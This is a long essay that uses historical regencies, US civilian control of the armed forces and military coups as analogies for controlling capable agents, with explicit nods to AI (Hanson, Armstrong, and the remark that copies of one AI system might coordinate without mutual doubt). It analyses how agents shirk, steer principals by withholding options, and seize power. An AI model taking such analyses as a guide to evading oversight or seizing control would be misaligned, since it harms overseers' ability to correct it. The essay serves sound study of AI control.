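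Edward V was twelve when he inherited the English throne in April 1483. He had grown up in the care of his mother's brother, Earl Rivers. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, the brother of Edward's father, intercepted the boy's party on the road to London, arrested Rivers and took charge of the king. The royal council accepted Richard as protector. In June he had Lord Hastings, one of Edward's chief supporters, beheaded without trial. Later that month he declared Edward and his younger brother illegitimate and took the throne. Nobody is known to have seen the boys after that summer, and most historians think they were murdered. Richard died in battle against a rival in 1485, too late to protect Edward.

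In 1 BCE, the throne of China's Han dynasty passed to Emperor Ping, who was eight. The senior empress dowager put her nephew Wang Mang in charge of the government. Wang Mang kept the boy's mother away from the capital, later destroyed most of her family, and married his own daughter to the emperor. When Ping died in 6 CE, Wang Mang passed over older candidates and chose an infant as heir, which would have let him rule as regent for many more years. In 9 CE, before that regency ended, he founded his own dynasty.

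Wang Mang modelled himself on the Duke of Zhou, a revered regent from a thousand years earlier who gave power back to his nephew. Many officials believed him. Nobody knows whether he planned to usurp the throne from the start, but for years experienced adults could not tell him from one of Cotra's saints.

Many other regents neither usurped the throne nor gave up power willingly. *Child Emperor vs Empress Dowager* (2020), on the Western Xia state in what is now north-western China, notes that by the time a young ruler came of age, the regent had spent years building influence at court, in the army and in society. The young ruler then had to win back power that was already legally his. Edward III of England did this at 17. According to Sky History, he and a group of friends surprised Roger Mortimer, his mother's lover and the country's effective ruler, at Nottingham Castle and had him executed.

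### Guarding the child against the guardian

One common safeguard was to give the regent's powers to a council. When Henry V of England died in 1422, his son was nine months old. The late king's brother Humphrey, Duke of Gloucester, claimed the regency, but the lords refused. They made him protector, responsible for defending the realm when his elder brother was abroad, and left most decisions to a council. Humphrey then needed the agreement of other powerful men for anything important, and they did not want him to gain at their expense. His office lapsed when the boy, Henry VI, was crowned at seven, and Henry did not lose his throne until he was an adult.

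A council can also give its power away. Henry VIII's will appointed sixteen executors to govern jointly for his nine-year-old son, Edward VI. Within days of Henry's death in 1547, they made Edward's uncle, Edward Seymour, protector, and soon shared out lands and titles among themselves. History Skills' *Child kings in European history* attributes Seymour's replacement by John Dudley to political opposition, military failures and a rebellion. The council could therefore still remove a protector, but Edward remained under the influence of first Seymour and then Dudley until he died at fifteen.

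Councils could also forbid acts that the child could never undo. In 1218, Henry III's council decided that nobody should make permanent grants in the king's name until he came of age. This barred a regent from giving away the king's estates, though he could still waste a year's income from them.

Another safeguard separated custody of the child from government of the realm. The child's guardian decides whom he meets and what he signs, and can kill him, while the regent controls the money and the soldiers. If these are different people, a usurper has to defeat one of them first. Charles V of France planned such a division in 1374. If he died early, one of his brothers would govern while the queen and other relatives brought up the children.

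In 1483, Richard first took custody of Edward V from Rivers. He then had to get hold of Edward's younger brother, because if Edward died while the brother was free, the brother would become king. The queen had taken the boy into sanctuary at Westminster Abbey, and Richard's men surrounded the abbey until she gave him up.

With a fixed age of majority, the regent does not decide when the child is ready to rule, and his rivals have a date on which they can demand that he step down. Charles V set the age for French kings at thirteen, but when he died in 1380, his brothers had his eleven-year-old son crowned almost at once. This ended the formal regency, but the boy's uncles kept real authority and governed in his name until he dismissed them at nineteen.

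An end date can also lead a regent to seize power if he fears what will happen to him afterwards. Richard's protectorship was likely to lapse at Edward's coronation, planned for June 1483. He would then have been at the mercy of a king whose uncle he had arrested, and some historians think he took the throne because he feared this.

English common law had a more precise rule for ordinary children who inherited land held in socage (in return for rent or some other fixed, non-military service). If the heir was under fourteen, guardianship went to the nearest relative who could not inherit the land if the child died. When the land came from the father's family, the guardian might be the mother or her brother. The fifteenth-century judge Sir John Fortescue said that giving a child to the next heir was like giving a lamb to a wolf. At fourteen, the child could demand an account of the profits.

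The socage rule did not apply to the crown, and kingdoms often did the opposite, because a regent needed rank and armed followers and the king's uncle usually had both. The rule would have excluded Richard, the nearest adult male heir. It would have allowed Marshal, but also Wang Mang, since neither had a claim to the throne. Keeping custody from the next heir removes the motive of an agent who can gain only by inheriting, but it does not stop one who is strong enough to seize the throne without a claim.

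### How often children lost their thrones

Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of child rulers whose agents betrayed them. Besides Edward V, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* mentions Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in present-day Thailand, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. It also mentions the Guangxu Emperor of China, but the Empress Dowager Cixi confined him when he was 27, so his case shows that a regent's advantage can last into the monarch's adulthood.

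One commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen the cases for their bad endings. If advisers deposed child monarchs no more often than adult ones, a wider gap in wisdom would not seem to make betrayal more likely. Comparing those two rates is the right test, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

The closest substitute is *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014), a study of 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800. It estimates that each extra year of age at accession raised a monarch's risk of losing the throne to domestic enemies by about 2%. Taken literally, this means that someone crowned at ten faced about a third less risk than someone crowned at thirty. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that nobles stayed loyal to a young monarch because he could reward them for decades.

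The result is fragile, since it disappears under an older classification that does not count murdered monarchs as deposed. The estimate also fits a single trend to all ages, so it may mostly reflect the difference between monarchs crowned at 25 and at 50. Because the study treats the child as the ruler even while a regent governs, a king who spent his whole reign as a puppet counts as a success.

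The rule of succession made a larger and more consistent difference. Domestic enemies deposed 16% of monarchs where the eldest son inherited, 49% where the elite elected the ruler and 57% where the throne passed to the ruler's brothers. Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to lose the throne as those succeeded by a son, although Kokkonen and Sundell do not regard this as conclusive. A brother close to the king's age cannot expect to outlive him by much, so he has more reason than a son to depose him. A child king is at greater risk than most, because he has no son and his heir may be a grown uncle.

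Chinese rulers of all ages were in danger from those close to them. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) counts 1,948 rulers over three thousand years and finds that 35.7% died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of the regicides, and relatives and trusted ministers were responsible for nearly all the rest. So even if child emperors were betrayed at a high rate, that alone would not show that their youth was the cause.

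A child monarch's survival also doesn't show that the regency governed well. Xiong (2024), in *Minor monarchs*, finds evidence that the age of China's emperors affected how well officials administered the state. *Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025) uses new data on child emperors to study regencies held by women. An emperor's mother usually had less to gain than an uncle from removing him, because custom almost entirely barred women from the throne. However, the evidence on the deposition of child monarchs in particular still consists of selected cases, including the three regencies described here.

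### Adults restraining adults

The danger to child kings in Europe declined over time. When the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his brothers murdered two of his young sons to keep them from claiming a share of power. By the eleventh century, History Today reports, such killings had become less common in many kingdoms, and youth was no longer a convincing reason to pass over an heir. The children were no stronger or shrewder than before, so their greater safety came from changes in the adults around them.

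Part of the change was in inheritance, which left boys with fewer adult relatives who had competing claims. The Church limited kings to one wife at a time, which reduced the number of possible heirs, as Kokkonen and Sundell explain in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. This made it easier for the eldest son to inherit everything, so nobles could predict who would be king and organise around him. Kings also presented their sons at ceremonies and had other powerful men promise to support them, though these promises were not always reliable. The future Alexander II of Scotland swore loyalty to Henry III in 1212, when Henry was four, but was fighting on Prince Louis's side four years later.

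Rival nobles were probably the strongest constraint on regents. A regent who made himself king would rule men who had been his equals and who knew the court as well as he did. The usurpers removed such people first. Richard arrested Rivers and killed Hastings before he took the crown, and Wang Mang destroyed the family of the emperor's mother. Once those adults were gone, neither child could protect himself.

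These cases support a modest version of Hanson's claim. A child could keep a throne while far more capable people governed for him, and a foolish regent was not obviously better, as Seymour's failures suggest. But the regent's real overseers were adults of roughly equal ability, not the child, so regencies cannot show that a weak principal can control a strong agent without such help.

Hanson could reply that this was his point, since he imagined the whole pool of agents becoming cleverer, which would include the regent's rivals. Wang Mang succeeded after making himself very hard to replace, which Hanson already lists as a condition that causes trouble. Hanson could add that the regents who betrayed their wards were not noticeably cleverer than those who stayed loyal. This is fair, but regents differed too little in intelligence for their record to show what a much cleverer regent would do.

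His reply also works only if the rivals prefer a child on the throne to dividing the kingdom among themselves. In England they usually did, because only one person could wear the crown and each lord feared that another would get it. Chlodomer's brothers were rivals too, but Frankish kings could divide a kingdom, and the brothers split the boys' land after killing them.

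## The United States armed forces under civilian command

Unlike the nobles who faced an English regent, the American president and Congress have no soldiers of their own to set against the forces they command. Those forces include about 1.3 million people on active duty and nearly 800,000 in the reserves and National Guard, according to Rosa Brooks's *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025). Yet in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, the political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn find no successful coup in American history and no serious attempt. They also note that almost every defence secretary since the 1940s has taken office worried that the military had gained too much influence.

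Part of the explanation is that a general can use force against the government only if his subordinates obey him, and each one who does risks prison if the others stay loyal. But officers in many other countries have overcome this difficulty, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

*The American Civil-Military Relationship*, an essay on Bret Devereaux's history blog ACOUP, traces the American military's habit of obeying civilians to an army camp at Newburgh, New York, in March 1783. Officers whom Congress had not paid circulated letters threatening that the army would refuse to disband. George Washington walked into their meeting unannounced and shamed them into backing down. Devereaux sees this as the start of a bargain in which soldiers stay out of domestic politics, politicians do not use them in it, and the public places unusual trust in the military.

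### Three accounts of why soldiers obey

The best-known theory comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he recommended "objective control", in which civilians decide on policy and let officers run military operations. In return, the officers keep out of politics and serve any legitimate government. Huntington thought this would keep an army both obedient and good at fighting. He considered it better than "subjective control", in which civilians intrude on the officers' work or one political group wins their loyalty.

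*Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas suit African democracies, raises the objection that Huntington's argument is circular. If a professional officer is by definition one who obeys civilians, professionalism cannot explain why he obeys. Huntington can avoid the circularity by saying that officers obey in exchange for autonomy, but then he is describing a contract, and one would expect officers to stop obeying when civilians violate that autonomy. Yet officers kept obeying during the Cold War, even though Feaver found that civilians habitually intruded on military matters (reported in Owens 2003, *Civilian Rumsfeld*).

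Germany is another difficulty for Huntington's argument. Its officers were famously professional, but by 1918 General Erich Ludendorff was effectively running the country. Devereaux concludes that war colleges and career paths do not by themselves make soldiers obedient.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that anyone could neatly separate military decisions from political ones. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that officers should understand politics and absorb the values of the society they serve. Soldiers who want roughly what other citizens want have less reason to resist the government those citizens elect.

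Conscription helped mix soldiers with civilians, but the United States ended it in 1973. Risa Brooks reports in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* that nearly 80% of recruits now have a relative who served, and that in surveys a sizeable minority of officers consider military culture superior to civilian society. The forces have obeyed for half a century without conscription, so conscription cannot have been essential to their obedience. Devereaux is still uneasy, because Rome's professional army also kept its old habits for decades before it became a political faction.

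Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) puts less weight on soldiers' beliefs and more on the consequences they expect for themselves. He treats the government as a principal and the military as its agent, and asks when the agent will obey.

### Working and shirking

In Feaver's model, officers "work" when they pursue what civilians want in the way civilians want it. Otherwise they "shirk", however hard they labour. For example, a general who spends his nights promoting a strategy the president has rejected is shirking.

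Civilians first choose how closely to monitor officers. Close monitoring takes time and expertise, and officers resent it because they value their autonomy. The officers then decide whether to work or shirk. Their choice depends on how far their preferences differ from the government's, how likely civilians are to detect shirking, and how likely civilians are to punish the shirking they detect. Feaver added the likelihood of punishment because economists usually assume punishment is automatic. In the earlier example of the hired manager, the monitor cancelled the bonus whenever he caught the manager coasting, but a president may not dare to dismiss a popular general.

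Suppose, to illustrate with invented numbers, that getting its way on a policy is worth 10 to the army's leadership and that punishment would mean a loss of 40. If civilians detect half of all shirking and punish four-fifths of what they detect, the expected loss from shirking is 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16, so the officers work. If the officers come to expect punishment in only two-fifths of detected cases, the expected loss falls to 8 and they shirk, although civilians are watching as closely as before. If they put the chance of punishment after detection below a quarter, even perfect monitoring will not make them work.

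According to Owens, Feaver finds that civilians and officers disagreed widely during the Cold War, but that officers mostly did what civilians wanted because monitoring was easy and they expected to be punished otherwise. In his account, officers shirked in the 1990s despite intrusive monitoring. The two sides disagreed more than before, and officers doubted that President Bill Clinton would punish anyone. A 1986 law had also strengthened the country's top military post, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Colin Powell, the chairman, scuttled Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly and kept his job, though Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, consider this clear insubordination.

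Fear and conscience are hard to tell apart in the model. Feaver allows that officers care about honour, and in the example, an officer who would lose 10 in self-respect by defying the president would obey without any monitoring. His conduct would look the same as that of an officer who feared dismissal. Not every departure from civilian wishes is calculated, either. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines each interpret ambiguous policies through their own culture, so two services can faithfully carry out the same instruction in different ways.

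Civilians have many ways to watch and punish the military:

| Lever | Who holds it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Congress | It sets the size and equipment of the forces, and the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time |
| Promotions | President and Senate | The Senate votes on every officer's rank, and for the top posts it votes on each person by name |
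| Dismissal | President and defence secretary | They can remove a commander, or make him retire at a lower rank and on less money |
| Military law | Military courts | They can dismiss or imprison an officer who disobeys a lawful order |
| Divided commands | Congress, by statute | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs may not command troops, and the regional commanders who do report to the defence secretary |
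| Inspectors | Congress and the Pentagon | They use audits, hearings and compulsory reports to look for wrongdoing |
| Rival services | The services themselves | Each has an interest in exposing another's failings |

Congress divided the commands on purpose. After Prussia's victories in the nineteenth century, most large European armies copied its general staff, a single body that planned for the whole army under one chief. Devereaux recounts that Congress repeatedly refused to create one because it feared that a general staff would escape civilian control. The weaker staff that Congress accepted in 1903 still had only 22 officers in 1914.

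Better information seems to have done more than harsher penalties to restrain officers far from home. In 1832, Captain John Downes far exceeded his orders when he burned Kuala Batu in Sumatra and killed hundreds of people. President Andrew Jackson criticised him only in private. Officers who exceeded their orders often received little or no punishment. Devereaux says the practice declined when faster communications let presidents direct distant forces themselves.

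All these controls depend on soldiers accepting them. Feaver concedes that civilians can punish a military only if it is willing to be punished. His model therefore describes everyday bargaining in a country whose officers already regard themselves as the government's agents, but it doesn't explain how they came to see themselves that way.

### Truman and MacArthur

General Douglas MacArthur commanded the American-led forces in the Korean War. By early 1951, after China had entered the war, President Harry Truman wanted a negotiated peace, but MacArthur wanted to extend the war into China. Truman feared this would draw in the Soviet Union and start a third world war.

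MacArthur began to conduct his own foreign policy. He let the Spanish and Portuguese governments know that he intended to widen the war, but Truman could not use the evidence in public because most of it was classified. In March, as Truman prepared to propose talks, MacArthur publicly threatened China. Then Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, read out a letter in which MacArthur criticised the president's strategy. Truman dismissed MacArthur within a week.

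The dismissal was deeply unpopular, and MacArthur came home to parades and an invitation to address Congress. But he gave up his command without resistance, and the troops in Korea obeyed his successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the services, supported Truman and told the Senate that MacArthur's plan was militarily unsound. Truman had been an artillery captain in the First World War and could hardly have won an argument about strategy with a general as celebrated as MacArthur on his own, but other generals made the argument for him.

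Truman enforced civilian control over MacArthur, but slowly. In December 1950 he ordered officials to clear their public statements on foreign policy, and MacArthur ignored the order for months before Truman dismissed him. Feaver thinks that because an unpopular president had dismissed a war hero, officers spent the rest of the Cold War expecting to be punished if they defied civilian leaders. That is plausible but hard to test, since officers may equally have learned to resist more quietly.

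MacArthur was also easy to catch. Nobody needed an inspector to discover a letter that a congressman had read aloud.

### One option for Afghanistan

Risa Brooks observes that open disobedience is rare in democratic militaries. Officers have subtler methods. Kohn, quoted in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020), says they can choose which alternatives to present, predict nasty consequences, leak information, approach friends in Congress, or carry out a decision so slowly that it fails. Most of this is legal. In *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, Maurer (2026) distinguishes criminal disobedience from breaches of the unwritten norms between soldiers and civilians, and regards both as critical threats to civilian supremacy.

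The 2009 review of the Afghan war shows how far an officer can go without disobeying anyone. President Barack Obama had 68,000 troops in Afghanistan, according to Global Issues' *Obama Weighs Options as Afghan War Enters Ninth Year* (2009). The Intercept (2021) reports that Generals Stanley McChrystal and David Petraeus wanted between 40,000 and 85,000 more to fight the insurgency and train a larger Afghan army and police force.

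Colonel Brand, in a study of the planning, describes how McChrystal's staff arrived at the figure of about 43,000 troops through an exhaustive analysis that matched troops to tasks. But that was the number McChrystal's own strategy required, and a president who doubted the strategy needed equally careful figures for a different one.

Obama spent two months asking for a range of options and felt that his advisers were steering him towards one, according to HuffPost's summary of the journalist Bob Woodward's account. On 11 November he told them, "You have given me one option." Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested that they had tried to present a range, according to Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*. Woodward also reports in his book *Obama's Wars* that Mullen tried to keep a plan for about 20,000 troops from reaching the White House, although his own deputy had worked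 on it.

In December, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops and begin to withdraw them in July 2011. A commentary from Middlebury College concludes that his advisers had left him few options and that he got little more than a smaller number of troops and a deadline. A New York Times account quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute suggests instead that he was sceptical at first but came to favour a temporary build-up as he learned more about the consequences of failure and narrowed the mission. Both accounts may be right, since much of what he learned about those consequences came from people who wanted the troops.

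The engineer in the earlier board example could get a bigger grant only by misreporting his costs. Obama's commanders may have believed every figure they gave him, but they could still steer him by leaving some alternatives undeveloped. A president without a military staff of his own would struggle to develop those alternatives himself. He kept formal authority over the decision, but the people who drew up the options had much of the real authority.

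The commanders influenced the war for a few years but did not gain permanent control of it. In June 2011, Obama announced a withdrawal. In an essay republished by KUNC (2011), Feaver called it extraordinarily risky and suspected that it served Obama's re-election, but he held that the president was within his rights. Joe Biden, who had opposed the large build-up as vice president, overruled senior officers as president and left Afghanistan in 2021. Nobody can calculate the agency loss, because nobody knows what Obama would have chosen from a fuller set of options.

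Presidents have a better chance of getting their way when generals disagree among themselves. In 2006, some generals advised George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq, while his key commanders advised against it. In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) argues that Bush would not have sent the troops if he had simply deferred to those commanders, and that overriding them outright might have caused a revolt of the generals that destroyed his political support for the plan. Feaver worked in Bush's White House at the time, so he is not a neutral judge of how well it managed the decision. But overruling officers does carry political risk, and Payne (2023) catalogues the methods civilians use to avoid it.

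Feaver and Kohn think a president is entitled to hear workable versions of the option he prefers, if only to find out why it would fail. They dislike many officers' use of the phrase "best military advice" because it implies that there is only one answer and that a president who rejects it will be blamed if it leaks. Risa Brooks would also spend more on civilian expertise, because someone has to notice when an option is missing. The staff of the congressional committees that oversee the military are sometimes too overworked or know too little to notice.

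On broader measures, the military does not appear to have taken over policy. Rosa Brooks judges that its leaders have lost about as many arguments as they have won since 2001. Military spending fell from 4.5% of national income in 2009 to 2.7% in 2024, but this partly reflects the end of two wars. The fall is also weak evidence about whether the military extracts rents, because people disagree on how much defence the country needs.

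Feaver has since moved closer to Huntington and Janowitz, whose reliance on professional values he criticized in 1996. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) decides that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". Thirty years of experience have convinced him that norms matter a great deal, because they build the trust that officers and civilians need to work together every day. He also acknowledges that the norm that elected civilians have "the right to be wrong" puts a particular strain on officers.

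### Obedience to a bad principal

In Feaver's model, officers who resist a foolish policy are shirking even if their resistance makes the country safer. He prefers "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking" because voters can remove a foolish president but not a general who has decided that he knows better. This argument is strong as long as the president's worst fault is poor judgement, but weaker if he wants to use the military against his opponents.

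In the first two months after he returned to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the Navy and Coast Guard, and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. In June he sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles to support his immigration policy, and later sent Guard troops to Washington. Rosa Brooks calls the dismissals a disturbing break with the past, but she writes that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military" at the moment.

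The dismissals continued in 2026. In April, during the war with Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, and two other generals, the commentator Tom Nichols writes in Political Wire's *Hegseth's War on America's Military* (2026). A longer extract in Reader Supported News, under the same title, adds that Hegseth had struck two Black men and two women, all colonels, from a list for promotion to general. By June he was also pushing out General Christopher Donahue, according to MacLean's *Is Pete Hegseth Firing the Wrong General?* (2026).

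In a discussion published by Lawfare, the defence scholar Kori Schake proposed testing civilian control by asking whether the president can dismiss any officer he wants and whether the military will carry out policies it has advised against. She thought the United States passed both tests. By then Trump had dismissed about 18 senior generals, and they had packed up and left. The Washington Examiner's *No, Trump is not creating a civil-military crisis* likewise stresses that officers may give advice but have no right to insist on it.

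These tests cannot detect a president who misuses his control. Devereaux thinks the greater danger now comes from civilian leaders. He cites Trump's partisan speech at Fort Bragg, where organisers chose the soldiers who stood behind the president based on their politics. If politicians keep treating the military as a political ally, Devereaux expects it to gradually lose its neutrality.

Harsh control can also damage the information that overseers need. Risa Brooks warns of what Carrie Lee calls indirect politicisation, in which officers guess what their leaders want to hear and adjust their advice to match. Brooks's research, as summarised by Blankshain, found an earlier example of the harm in the planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Civilian leaders were clearly dominant but distrusted the officers, and their heavy-handed oversight cut short discussion of what would happen after the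 invasion. In Feaver's model, a high chance of punishment deters shirking, but in practice it also deters honest advice if officers cannot tell whether their superiors are punishing shirking or honesty.

Officers must disobey illegal orders, but Feaver and Kohn explain that military law makes no exception for orders that an officer considers immoral or unwise. Feaver and Kohn also oppose resignation in protest by top commanders, because those commanders could use the threat of a political crisis to impose their preferences. Whether officers can refuse an order therefore depends largely on who decides what is legal, so the dismissal of the services' top lawyers matters more than their small number suggests.

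Huntington wrote that the German officers who served Hitler "come off well" by the standards of soldiers. Devereaux rejects this as an apology for men who helped one party destroy a democracy and murder its citizens. Most of them obeyed the head of their government, but their obedience made him more dangerous.

Officers should not simply refuse to obey a leader they consider bad. An army that chooses which elected leaders to obey has put itself in charge, and nothing ensures that it will choose well. Many people were grateful when General Mark Milley declined to use the military to break up protests during Trump's first term, but because of this risk, Devereaux warns Trump's opponents against hoping that soldiers will remove him.

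The Constitution instead divides authority over the military between the president, who commands it, and Congress, which controls its money, rules and senior appointments. This protects the country from a bad president only if Congress uses its powers, and Devereaux thinks Congress has yielded much of its authority over the military since the 1930s. An officer who considers a lawful order disastrous may say so to the president in private, and to Congress if its members ask.

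## Soldiers who seize power, and what prevention costs

The United States has never had a successful coup, but around half the world's countries have had military coups since the 1950s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) introduced the dataset that many researchers use to count coups. It defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the country's leader, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

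### How often it happens

By the end of 2023, the dataset listed 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. This averages to about one attempt per country every 25 years and one success every 50. The rate varied widely between countries. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Mexico had none.

Half of coup attempts succeed partly because failure can mean prison or death, so few officers try without a fair chance of winning. The dataset also leaves out plots that the authorities broke up before anyone acted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which counts more broadly and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Nobody can count the officers who could have seized power but never considered it, though they would be the best evidence that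 civilian control works.

Coups have become rarer since the late 1960s, according to The NewsHawks. Africa has had more attempts than any other region. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* reports an average of about four attempts a year there between 1960 and 2000, and two a year between 2000 and 2019. In the decade before 2021, about one coup a year succeeded worldwide, according to Noon Post.

Five coups succeeded in 2021 alone, four of them in Africa. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful African coups between August 2020 and November 2025, including two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. The United Nations Development Programme's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) counts nine African countries, 17% of the continent's total, where somebody has taken power unconstitutionally since 2020. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) notes that soldiers seized power in Madagascar and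 Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin, all within eight weeks in late 2025. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to their data, so the totals are provisional.

### The guardianship dilemma

A government needs an army that can defeat its enemies, but such an army can usually defeat the government too. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli saw it in Renaissance Italy, where he thought a capable mercenary captain would oppress his employer and an incapable one would ruin him. A few countries, such as Costa Rica, avoid the dilemma by having no army, but most governments consider that too dangerous.

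*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a ruler has less to fear from her army when she faces a serious threat. The usual view is that she has most to fear then, because the threat forces her to strengthen the army. The paper models one ruler and one general, who either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards has to face an enemy, so a general who seizes power and then loses the war gains nothing.

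To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the army is four times as strong as the forces guarding the palace. In the model, relative strength sets the odds, so a coup succeeds four times in five. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth 0.4, and defeat by anyone is worth 0. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.2 whether or not it succeeds.

With no enemy, a coup is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to him and loyalty is worth 0.4, so he attempts the coup. If the enemy is three times as strong as the army, the army wins only a quarter of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0, so he stays loyal.

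| Enemy's strength (palace forces = 1, army = 4) | Army's chance of beating the enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enemy | – | 0.40 | 0.60 | Coup |
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Indifferent |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.00 | Loyalty |

The enemy reduces the value of both the throne and the general's present job, while the coup costs him as much as before.

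The ruler can therefore trust a larger army when the enemy is stronger. With the same payoffs, the largest army she can trust has a strength of about 2.2 against an enemy of strength 1, 4 against an enemy of 4, and about 8.2 against an enemy of 12. But this limit grows more slowly than the enemy's strength, so the chance of winning with the largest trusted army falls from 69% to 50% and then to 41%. In the model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always avoid a coup, but sometimes only by keeping a weaker army than the country needs.

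The danger returns if the general knows more about the enemy than she does. Suppose she expects an enemy of strength 4 and builds an army of 4, but the enemy's strength turns out to be 1. The general then prefers a coup. If she builds an army of only 2.2 to guard against this and the enemy's strength is 4, the country's chance of winning is 36% instead of 50%.

A ruler could ask her general how strong the enemy is, but he knows that she will cut his budget if he admits the enemy is weak. McMahon and Slantchev point out in their online *Appendix C* that rulers who understand this motive may also disbelieve accurate warnings. Separate intelligence services can help, but Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, still misjudged the threat in the 1967 war with Israel, partly because he and his officers were at odds. Victory is also risky, because a general who was loyal only because of the enemy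 has no reason to stay loyal once the enemy is gone. A ruler may therefore prefer not to defeat an enemy completely.

The evidence for the model is mixed. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups were less likely when a country was at war or in a crisis. But jihadist insurgents have threatened Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger for years, and soldiers have overthrown the government in all three since 2020. Niger's coup leader said he acted because the president had failed to make the country safe. The model excludes this motive, because its general fights the enemy equally well before and after a coup. An officer who thinks the government is losing the war may see a coup as his best chance of surviving it. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 1999 that foreign threats strengthen civilian control and domestic ones weaken it, which fits these three countries better than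 the model does.

Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, observes that soldiers can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight a rebellion or put down an uprising. He thinks this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, which often survive a change of regime and so have little need to save the old one. In October 2025, an elite unit in Madagascar sided with young protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. The same unit had helped bring him to power in 2009, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*.

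### Waiting to see who wins

In the model, the general decides alone, but a real general needs other officers to join him, and most of them will hear of the plot only when it begins. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers don't want to be on the losing side or to fight one another, so many wait and then join whichever side they expect to win.

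Suppose a colonel gains 10 by backing the winner and loses 10 by backing the loser, and that supporting the government is worth an extra 2 to him because he believes in it. He will still join a coup if he thinks it has more than a 55% chance of succeeding. Without that belief, he would join above 50%, so his belief in the government matters much less than his guess about who will win.

Each officer is guessing what the others will do, so a coup can succeed simply because officers think it is succeeding. This is why plotters rush to seize radio and television stations. UNDP recounts that in Benin in December 2025, soldiers briefly held the state broadcaster and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon's staff replied that he was safe and that the army was regaining control, and the coup failed.

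Spain had a similar contest on 23 February 1981, a little over five years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, into parliament and took the deputies hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Several other regional commanders waited. The plotters had said that King Juan Carlos was on their side, which was believable because Franco had chosen him as his successor.

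The king spent the evening telling the commanders by telephone that he opposed the coup. Shortly after one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. The generals he had called already knew his position, but after the broadcast each also knew that all the others knew it, so anyone who now joined Milans del Bosch could expect few others to follow. The tanks left the streets before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

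The broadcast may get more credit than it deserves, since many commanders had already decided what to do after the telephone calls. The king's order also mattered only because officers regarded him as their commander-in-chief. But he did not have to win over the officers who disliked democracy. He had no force that could have beaten the army, and he managed without one because its officers were unsure of one another. Copies of a single AI system might not have that doubt.

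### Making coups harder

Feaver's model of monitoring and punishment assumes that officers will accept punishment. Rulers who cannot count on this try to make a coup impossible to organise, which political scientists call coup-proofing.

Rulers often counterbalance the army by setting up presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside its command, which plotters then have to defeat or win over. They also rotate commanders before they can build a personal following, station units far from the capital, and require units to communicate only through headquarters. Rulers plant informers among the officers too, so a colonel who sounds out a colleague about a coup cannot be sure that the colleague is not an informer.

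Rulers can test loyalty formally, but many instead promote people who would suffer if the regime fell. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with members of his own Sunni Arab minority. McMahon and Slantchev agree that a ruler should choose generals from a privileged group, but they think she should choose the ablest people in it. An incompetent general would waste expensive equipment, so a skilled one costs her no more, and she can limit the danger he poses by giving him fewer troops. Their advice assumes that she controls how much force he has, which is harder when he can recruit allies.

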